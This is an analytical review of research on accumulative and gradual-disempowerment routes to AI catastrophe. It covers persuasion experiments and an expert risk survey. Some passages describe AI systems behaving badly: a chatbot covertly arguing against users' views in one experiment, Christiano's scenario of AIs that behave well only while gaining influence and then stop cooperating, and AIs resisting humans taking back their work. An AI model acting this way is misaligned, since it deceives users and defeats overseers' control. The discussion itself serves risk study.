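| Power | Nuclear war causes a nuclear winter, famine and perhaps extinction | Mixed: climate models, which other modellers dispute |
| Information | AI chooses search results and posts to maximise revenue | Good: many sources describe this business model |
| Information | These choices spread anger, division and false information | Fair: several studies, and a Russian campaign in 2016 that used Facebook's feed to gather like-minded users into large groups |
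| Information | A divided and misinformed public cooperates less in a pandemic | Fair: conspiracy theories about Covid-19 and vaccines spread on social media, but they don't estimate how many deaths this caused |
| Information | The poor response turns a pandemic into an existential catastrophe | Weak: they cite authors who fear such a pandemic, but not evidence of how much a poor response would add |

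The evidence is strongest for AI's immediate effects on society and much weaker for the steps that would lead from those effects to a disaster. Those steps could still happen, but a reader can accept that social media spreads false information without accepting that disaster will follow.

The conclusion is also modest, because even a tiny increase in risk would make AI a risk factor. For example, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate that training one language model released 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The link to climate change is direct and well documented, but 300 tonnes is less than a hundred-millionth of the world's annual emissions.

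They mostly leave out the benefits of AI, so their paper can't show whether AI raises the total risk. For example, software that helps scientists design vaccines might reduce the danger from pandemics more than social media increases it.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also draw all their links as a diagram, in which tensions between countries affect five of the six sources of risk and government surveillance affects only one, the rise of a permanent repressive regime. From this they tentatively conclude that tensions between countries deserve more research, but they call such deductions "speculative at best". They are right to be cautious, since counting links ignores their strength, and one strong link could matter more than several weak ones.

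### From separate harms to a collapse

In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's chains, the last step is usually a familiar danger, such as a nuclear war. Kasirzadeh describes a collapse that doesn't need one. She contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects, as when a superintelligence turns the world into paperclips. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

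She compares the accumulative hypothesis to climate change, in which each emission is harmless by itself. To explain how small harms might grow, she uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. It follows a disruption through four stages, which a banking crisis can illustrate:

1. One bank's AI system starts to underestimate the risk of its loans.
2. Other banks rely on its estimates, so the error spreads.
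3. The extra lending pushes up house prices, which makes the loans look even safer, and the error grows.
4. Some borrowers default, banks stop trusting one another, and lending suddenly freezes.

Kasirzadeh applies this reasoning to the economy, politics and the armed forces together. In politics, for example, a government might watch its citizens more closely, citizens might resist, and the government might respond with more surveillance. In this scenario, many AI systems each disrupt one part of society, and society gradually loses its ability to correct the problems. No single system has to reach every part, as a superintelligence would in the decisive case.

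Kasirzadeh doesn't put numbers on this process. The following illustration is not hers and uses invented figures. Suppose that a society has 100 points of resilience and needs 40 of them to get through a large blackout. It suffers from four harms: false information, unstable markets, intrusive surveillance and insecure computers. Each costs 10 points by itself, so all four would leave 60. But suppose that each harm also makes each of the others worse, by 15% of its own size. Then

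size of each harm = 10 + 3 × 0.15 × size of each harm

size of each harm = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.45) ≈ 18.2

The four harms now cost about 73 points and leave 27, which is too few.

| Case | Cost of each harm | Resilience left | Survives the blackout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harm alone | 10 | 90 | Yes |
| Four harms that don't affect one another | 10 | 60 | Yes |
| Four harms, each worsening the others by 10% of its size | 14.3 | 43 | Barely |
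| Four harms, each worsening the others by 15% of its size | 18.2 | 27 | No |
| The same, but people undo 30% of each harm | 10.2 | 59 | Yes |

A fairly small change in how strongly the harms reinforce one another determines whether this society survives. People's response does too, because undoing 30% of each harm cancels almost all of the reinforcement. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real society, so the accumulative hypothesis is very hard to test, even though it is easy to illustrate.

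### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh's worked scenario, called the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids. Both democracies and dictatorships monitor their citizens constantly. Automation has destroyed many jobs, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

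Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets crash and riots break out. Because people no longer trust their governments or one another, they can't agree on a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The scenario assumes AI that is less capable than the AI in a superintelligence takeover but very widely deployed, with assistants and agents in almost every part of life. This AI is still more advanced than the recommendation software that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen discuss, since it maintains and improves itself well enough to prevent many new jobs from appearing.

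The triggering event, simultaneous blackouts on three continents, would be a global emergency even for a healthy society, so the story doesn't show that the collapse depends on accumulated weakness. A better illustration would start with a shock that societies have survived before, such as a regional blackout or an ordinary recession, and explain why they don't survive it this time.

### Two experiments on persuasion

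Manipulation is one of the few ingredients that researchers can test directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In most of them, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

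The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. They shifted participants' views by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI shifted them 4.6 points more than that. When participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, AI also increased donations by about 21p per person, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers.

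AI seems to win by providing more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, but participants were very bad at noticing when the claims were false. This supports Kasirzadeh's fear that AI could mislead people on a large scale.

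However, five to ten months later the shift in people's views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after four and a half months the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

In ordinary life, people also rarely sit down for a 14-minute argument with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot and four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

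| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Equivalent shift in a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The shift of 1 percentage point is too small to distinguish from chance, although the effect on the broader measure of attitudes is just large enough to do so. The chatbot was limited mainly by a lack of opportunities to bring up basic income. Four in ten of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mention the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. For those who did see its arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

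Weekly surveys also found no clear sign that the harm was accumulating, and users whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to argue were no more persuaded than other users. Users in the covert group were more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people but would probably lose more customers.

Together, the experiments imply that AI's skill at persuasion is a poor guide to its influence on society, because influence also depends on how often people have persuasive conversations with it. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, AI assistants constantly pressure people and adapt to each person. To do that, they need access to people's attention, which the covert chatbot mostly failed to get.

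The covert experiment is weaker evidence against Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's information chain, since a social media feed doesn't have to wait for its users to raise a subject. The experiment also tested one issue and one deliberately restrained chatbot for eight weeks, while Kasirzadeh imagines many systems acting for years. Neither experiment measured whether people lose trust in institutions, which could happen without anyone changing their mind about a policy.

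Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe another way harm might build up. Someone upset after an argument might repeatedly ask a chatbot whether other people can be trusted. Each sympathetic answer could be reasonable, but together they might make the person more suspicious. Li, Jiang and Liu present this only as a possibility and note that repeated use can also help people. Finding out which happens would take more long-term experiments like the one on basic income.

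### Would societies recover?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario only makes matters worse, as though society would slide into disaster without real opposition. People usually respond when things go wrong. His examples are the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 and the Hollywood writers who demanded limits on AI in 2023.

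Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, but in her worked scenario nothing people do helps much. The events of 2026 suggest this is too pessimistic. After its agents misbehaved, for example, OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its controls. But opposition doesn't always make society safer. Jedlička expects that AI could cause serious conflict between those who profit from it and those who lose their livelihoods, and in a fragile society that conflict might itself be one of the harms that add up.

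The main objection is that even a complete collapse need not be an existential catastrophe. Past civilisations have collapsed, and the survivors or their neighbours built new ones. Kasirzadeh replies that no earlier civilisation was as interconnected as today's. Covid-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The western half of the Roman Empire fell while the eastern half survived for almost another thousand years, but a modern collapse might leave no functioning region to help the others recover.

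This is her best reply, but it explains why a collapse might be worldwide without explaining why it would be permanent. Covid-19 is a poor example of a permanent collapse because economies recovered, helped by vaccines that international cooperation had made possible.

Luisa Rodriguez studied whether a collapse of civilisation would lead fairly directly to extinction, and she thinks global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill everyone (80,000 Hours, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*). But her study didn't include an estimate of the chance that survivors would remain at a low level of technology indefinitely, so it is better evidence against extinction than against a collapse without recovery.

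Kasirzadeh's argument would be easier to defend if she claimed only that accumulated harms can increase existential risk by leaving societies too divided to prevent a nuclear war or contain a pandemic. That could be true even if the harms could never cause a permanent collapse by themselves. But this is essentially Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's conclusion, so the accumulative hypothesis would no longer describe a separate pathway to existential catastrophe.

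### Monitoring and stress tests

Kasirzadeh concludes that decisive and accumulative catastrophes require different safeguards. She recommends central control of the most advanced AI to prevent the decisive kind, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons. For the accumulative kind, she recommends a network of regulators that each watch one part of society, share what they find and look for signs that the combined damage is approaching a threshold. She also thinks researchers should stop treating everyday harms, such as false information and loss of privacy, as a separate subject from existential risk.

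The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh supports the accumulative hypothesis with the example of financial crises. After decades of deregulation, banks held less cash in reserve. When one ran short, it could borrow from another, so small failures didn't lead to stricter rules, and the whole system became fragile without anyone correcting it. If AI weakens society in the same way, governments can't count on a timely warning from a minor accident. Vredenburgh suggests developing something like central banks' stress tests, which estimate how well banks would cope with a sudden shock.

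Stress tests work for banks because regulators know roughly how much money a bank needs to survive a given loss, but nobody knows how much distrust or surveillance a society can survive. Kasirzadeh leaves those thresholds to future research. A chatbot's covert arguments are easier to monitor. Velez and colleagues point out that these arguments have to appear in the chatbot's answers, so outside auditors could detect them by regularly asking it the same questions.

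Regulators also have to decide whether to assess AI products separately or together. As Vredenburgh argues, one more AI product usually adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so even a cautious regulator that judges each product separately could approve them all. The same regulator might refuse approval if it judged their combined effect.

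## The analysis of gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of a society that keeps functioning, whereas Kasirzadeh's accumulated harms end in a collapse. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes, consent and attention. If AI replaces these contributions, companies and governments will have less reason to look after people. This could happen without anyone plotting against humanity, and without any AI system seeking power or suddenly becoming much more capable.

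People influence institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do so without trying, because a company that can't find workers or a government that can't collect taxes has to change. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more and is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

### Economy, culture and state

A farmer grows coffee for strangers because they can pay for it, and most of them can pay because they are paid for their work. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output.

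Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave them few other tasks to move to. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task. A few years of rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that workers' position is secure.

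People might still live well on shares or government payments while having less and less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and it could be hard to notice while output grew quickly. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities.

Cultural ideas have survived only if people kept repeating them, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it would eventually run out of believers. Many harmful ideologies have still lasted for generations, but this limit has ruled out the worst cases. AI systems that write, recommend and read one another's work could keep an idea going long after it had stopped doing people any good.

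One small example of AI text feeding back into AI began in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned into a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from another company, takes on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney is a weaker example of culture escaping human control, because people did most of the spreading.

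Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state that wants a productive economy also has to educate its population, and Kulveit and colleagues think this education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. The plotters of an AI-enabled coup would deliberately end their dependence on police officers' obedience, but a government might also automate its police just to save money and later find that it no longer had to worry about protests.

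People could lose their influence over the law in much the same way. If AI drafts bills, advises politicians and interprets the results, people may still vote and politicians may still sign bills without understanding what they have chosen.

### A government that stops living on wages

An example with invented figures shows how the pressure on a government could change. Suppose a country produces $1,000 billion a year, of which workers receive 60% and companies keep the rest as profit. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. Then AI-run companies double the country's output, while total wages fall by two-thirds.

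| Billions of dollars a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 200 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,800 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 60 |
| Tax on profits | 80 | 360 |
| Total revenue | 260 | 420 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 14% |
| Revenue lost if a fifth of wages disappears | 36 | 12 |
| Revenue lost if a fifth of profits disappears | 16 | 72 |

The government is much richer, but it now has more to lose by upsetting companies than by upsetting workers. Before the change, a strike that wiped out a fifth of wages would have cost it more than twice as much as the departure of companies that earned a fifth of profits. Afterwards, losing the companies would cost six times as much as the strike. The table understates this shift, because a strike in the old economy would also have cut profits.

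The country could easily afford to look after its people. Workers' after-tax income has fallen by $280 billion, and the government could replace all of it without cutting other spending by raising the tax on profits from 20% to about 27%. But workers, who could once press for such a policy by striking, would now have to rely mostly on their votes.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to that of rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and can use it to keep elites and the army loyal. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and recommends taxing AI before governments lose their reason to do so.

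The token tax paper describes most citizens of the oil states Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia. Many Saudis live comfortably but have almost no say in how the country is run, which is closer to relative disempowerment. Norway also earns a great deal from oil but has remained a democracy. It was one before it found the oil, so strong institutions may matter more than the source of a government's money. Pensioners are another counterexample, because they do little paid work but politicians still court their votes.

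### How one loss speeds up the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power can shape laws and public attitudes, so people may not be able to rely on one kind of influence to protect another, for example by voting for laws that protect jobs. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both. A company that profits from replacing workers could do the same, and looser laws would then increase the profits that pay for its lobbying.

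Attempts to repair one system can weaken another. If a state pays everyone an income out of taxes on AI, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If the state restricts manipulative AI content, it gains power over what its critics can say. Giving voters more direct control over the state would help with both problems, but would also make the state more vulnerable to whoever shapes public opinion.

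These are reasons to think the losses could reinforce one another, but they don't show that this is the more likely outcome. The same connections can also protect people, as when angry voters get a government to break up a monopoly. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate which effect is stronger or give a probability of disempowerment. They do quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who believes there is a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to artificial general intelligence in a way that leads to extinction. Many other researchers would put the figure far lower.

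### Christiano's earlier version

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that are quick to measure. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources.

In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", a police force with AI that is very good at reducing complaints might hide its failures and discourage people from complaining. Investors might own shares in hugely profitable companies but have advisers who manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world. People would notice and correct such problems for a while, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct without AI, which would have measurable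 goals of its own.

He also describes "going out with a bang", in which some AI systems seek influence and behave well only as long as that helps them gain it. During a war or a natural disaster, many of them stop cooperating at about the same time, and people depend on them too heavily to recover. Carlsmith later analysed a similar pathway.

Both scenarios assume that developers have failed to make AI do what they intend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if every system did its own job properly. For instance, an AI system that maximises a company's profit as intended has no reason to keep employing people who cost more than they produce.

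Christiano has also explained why people might be unable to reverse the process. In an interview with AXRP (2021), he imagined that people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers. People would then have no other way to get the work done. The AIs, which would be doing almost everything in the world, would oppose any attempt to take the work back and would be powerful enough to stop it.

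### What the argument assumes

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require superintelligence, but it does require three other things:

1. AI is cheaper than people and good enough across most work, including the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into.
2. Competition rewards whoever adopts AI, so a company or country that keeps people in charge loses ground.
3. No rule that keeps people in charge lasts, because governments don't pass one, later repeal it or can't enforce it.

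The capability assumption is as much about price as about skill. If AI did a clerk's job with twice as many mistakes at a fiftieth of the cost, many employers would accept the mistakes. But "most work" is a demanding standard, since it includes nursing, plumbing and other physical jobs that would need good, cheap robots. The most extreme outcomes, in which nobody can understand the laws or the economy, seem to need AI well beyond human ability. Relative disempowerment is therefore the more relevant danger from AI short of superintelligence.

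The other two assumptions are about deployment, and the third is easier to challenge. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. Yet rich countries have kept their bans on child labour for generations, although children are cheap to employ. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these countries also needed educated adults, so the economic benefits of the bans made up for their cost, which might not be true of a rule that reserved decisions for people.

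"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests several remedies, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation, and AI delegates that argue for individual people's interests. But it acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Would owners and voters keep control?

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that people would still own the companies. If wages disappeared, profits would go to shareholders, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. Davidson accepts that a few owners and officials might end up with enormous power, even if none of them had set out to seize it. But he doesn't see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would become powerless if their AI did what they wanted. He guesses that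 such a loss of power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, similarly argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Legal rights don't always bring real control, however. English landowners were powerful when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs, an example that Kulveit and colleagues take from the writer Beren Millidge. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how much they collect. But English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed one and drove another from his throne. If people gave up power only after struggles like these, the process would be rough and easy to notice.

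Davidson makes a good case that some people would keep their power, but everyone else could still lose theirs. If a few hundred people controlled the world's AI and nobody could ever take it from them, humanity as a whole would have lost its influence. As with the rule that follows a coup, it is doubtful that such an arrangement could last forever.

### Would AI advisers warn people?

Leaders would also have AI to advise them. Davidson argues that truthful assistants would tell them where their policies were leading, and that a few dozen powerful people ought to be able to agree to stop.

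Good advice from AI assistants might not be enough to prevent disempowerment. Leaders already ignore good advisers, and a warning doesn't change competitive incentives like those that led the two companies to cut safety work. Davidson also has superintelligent assistants in mind, and weaker ones might miss a slow, complicated loss of influence, just as human experts might.

Davidson tries to improve the argument he is criticising, and finds the result more convincing than he expected. In his version, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete for users. Most people choose AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. They also come to believe that AI systems deserve to spend resources on their own projects, even worthless ones. Truthful AI is still on sale, but a shrinking minority wants it.

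*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests an earlier stage. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If the people in these teams let the assistants' judgement replace their own, their work may reflect values that people working without AI would not have chosen. The teams could still outcompete those people because they are faster, and their way of working would then spread.

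### Would people notice and ban dangerous uses?

Davidson thinks that preparing for gradual disempowerment is less urgent than preparing for a takeover or a coup, because a slow process gives people time to respond. Once the process has begun, society will understand the problem better and will have better AI to help.

Jedlička makes the same objection to Kulveit and colleagues as to Kasirzadeh, and adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers believe a healthy bank is about to fail, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, fear of losing influence to AI could lead to strikes and new laws long before AI could replace most workers. Some of that fear already exists. In a 2025 survey cited in DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk. Governments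 and schools also restrict technology for much less serious reasons. Dutch secondary schools, for example, have banned phones from lessons because they distract pupils.

Christiano expects no clear moment at which most people agree that society has gone wrong, because people would be getting richer and experts would argue about whether AI-run companies were worse than ordinary ones. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

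A ban would also be hard to time, because it would be easiest to pass and enforce while people still ran the newspapers, courts and ministries, when the danger would look smallest. The slow pace is reassuring only if people use the time to act, which counts against Davidson's advice to wait.

### Young workers and AI research in 2026

If AI is beginning to replace people, the effect should appear first in jobs that AI does well. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, looked for it in American payroll data. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI. In less exposed occupations it grew by about 10%. Compared with keeping pace, employment in the exposed occupations was therefore at

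0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 81%

of its expected level, a gap of 19%. A year earlier the gap was 15%. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs, and mainly in occupations where AI tends to do tasks instead of helping people with them. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI came into wide use. It is also larger in their data than in national surveys. Still, it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology companies.

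French data show a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* (2026) puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at companies that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other companies.

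In Canada, by contrast, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI explains the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a more general cause. DG Trésor considers it too early to determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because companies' use of AI is still modest and partly because AI can also make workers more productive and increase demand for them.

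AI companies are further along in handing their own work over to AI. The success rate of OpenAI's research and coding agents on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026. These rates cover only the tasks that people chose to delegate, so they don't measure how much of the company's research AI does. But they show that AI can replace a growing amount of skilled human work, including some of the work of building AI.

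People can lose their work to AI without losing their influence. A 23-year-old who can't find a job as a programmer has lost income and perhaps a career, but can still vote for a party that promises to tax AI. OpenAI's managers could still halt training of their most capable models in September, although agents were doing some of the research. Disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki define it, requires a permanent loss of such means of changing course, and people have not lost them.

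The hiring figures could still be an early sign. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. A company that hires no junior programmers today will have fewer senior ones in ten years, when it may need them to judge whether its AI is doing good work. It could then still have the legal right to overrule its AI but employ no one who knows when to do so.

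Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures of disempowerment, such as labour's share of output, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how much democratic processes still affect what governments do. A lasting fall in labour's share, followed by governments paying less attention to voters, would be much stronger evidence for their argument than a drop in hiring.

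## How 272 experts ranked the risks

Carlsmith put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5% and later at more than 10%, but most of the other analysts avoid probabilities. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The highest average answer was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. However, the survey's definition of a catastrophe included events far smaller than an existential one.

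### Three rounds of estimates

The study's core research team, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see what the others answered and why, and can then change their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group by reputation alone. The first round took place in September 2025 and the other two in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three.

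To qualify, experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. About two-thirds worked at universities or other research organisations, and only 4% at leading AI companies. Many of the experts are among the paper's authors, who include Bucknall and ÓhÉigeartaigh.

Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately didn't specify which efforts, so the experts may have had quite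 different policies in mind.

### What counted as a catastrophe

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including these four:

| Kind of harm | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 1 to 99 casualties | Up to 1 million deaths | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
| Financial loss | $1 million to $100 million | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion or more |
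| Infrastructure | Several towns lose services | Several cities lose power | Several countries lose power |
| Democracy | Systematic voter suppression | An authoritarian takeover | Worldwide collapse of democracy, or authoritarian lock-in |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to rate it by the worst one, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. A loss of $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost, therefore counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies. Human extinction is in the same category, so an estimate of 21.5% covers both extinction and lesser outcomes such as a very expensive cyberattack.

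The lowest death toll that counts as catastrophic is one million, about 0.012% of the world's population, whereas authoritarian lock-in could amount to permanent disempowerment. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the entries in a column may not be equally bad, and suggest that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

It's also unclear what it means for AI to cause a harm. One expert asked whether the study was measuring all harm involving AI or only harm that wouldn't have happened without it. If hackers use AI to cause a blackout they could have caused anyway, the blackout counts only under the first reading.

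### Likelihood and severity give different orders

Saeri and colleagues rank the risks by average severity, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. A risk can have a high average without being especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one risk has a 25% chance of catastrophic harm and a 75% chance of minor harm, which scores 2. Another has a 10% chance of catastrophic harm and a 90% chance of severe harm, which scores 4. Their averages are

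0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.75

0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × 4 = 4.1

The second risk is more severe on average, but the first is two and a half times as likely to end in catastrophe.

The table lists eight of the risks by their likelihood of causing a catastrophe. The 17% for environmental harm comes from the trade publication PPC Land, and the figure for misalignment is derived from how much it falls under pragmatic mitigations.

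| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations | Place by average severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% | 1st |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% | 3rd |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% | 4th |
| Environmental harm | 17% | – | 12% | Below 5th |
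| Misalignment | About 17% | – | 9% | Below 5th |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% | 2nd |
| Governance failure | 14% | – | – | Below 5th |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 7% | 5th |

Competition ranks second by severity but no higher than fourth by likelihood, and false information ranks fifth by severity but no higher than eighth by likelihood. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mistakenly presents the five most severe risks as the five most likely. It also describes the top figure as a one-in-five chance of harm that could kill millions, although the figure also covers purely financial disasters.

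The exact order means little in either ranking. The average severity of the top five ranges only from 3.44 to 3.49, and the intervals for likelihood overlap. Those intervals show how precisely the study measured the panel's average, not how much the experts disagreed. An average of 20% could mean everybody said 20%, or four-fifths of the experts said 5% and the rest said 80%. Saeri and colleagues report that opinions about the chance of catastrophe differed sharply, especially for risks with no historical precedent, such as misalignment.

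Different people also rated different risks, and specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject. One question avoids this problem because all 272 experts could choose up to three risks from the whole list as their greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and power centralisation second, with 23.5%. Neither competition nor environmental harm was in the top five. The worry about weapons and concentrated power is therefore not confined to specialists in those subjects.

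The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If 18 such risks were independent, and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The risks aren't independent. If AI helped someone build a biological weapon, the resulting pandemic could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. It could also count under competition if a developer had rushed the model out. For this reason, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%.

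### How advanced the AI has to be

None of the definitions given to the experts mentions superintelligence. Six of the eight risks in the table are about what people do with AI or how they manage it, and those problems already exist. For example, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines environmental harm partly by data centres' energy use.

The other two, dangerous capabilities and misalignment, both include AI that spreads copies of itself, and misalignment also includes AI that seeks power. Agents had shown early forms of some of this behaviour by late 2026, but causing a catastrophe this way would probably require more capable systems. Only one of the 24 risks, the mistreatment of AI systems that might be sentient, clearly depends on something that may not exist.

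The experts also had to guess how capable AI would be by 2030. One expected models to reliably do software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours. Another thought many narrow systems, each pursuing a goal such as profit, were more likely within five years than a single superintelligence. Others may have expected superintelligence by 2030, since nobody told them to rule it out.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio, covers many of the same dangers. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) cites its conclusion that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. But the report also found that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

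Experts disagree more about future systems than about current ones. The first edition of Bengio's report, from January 2025, recorded that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some thought the probability modest but the consequences bad enough to deserve attention.

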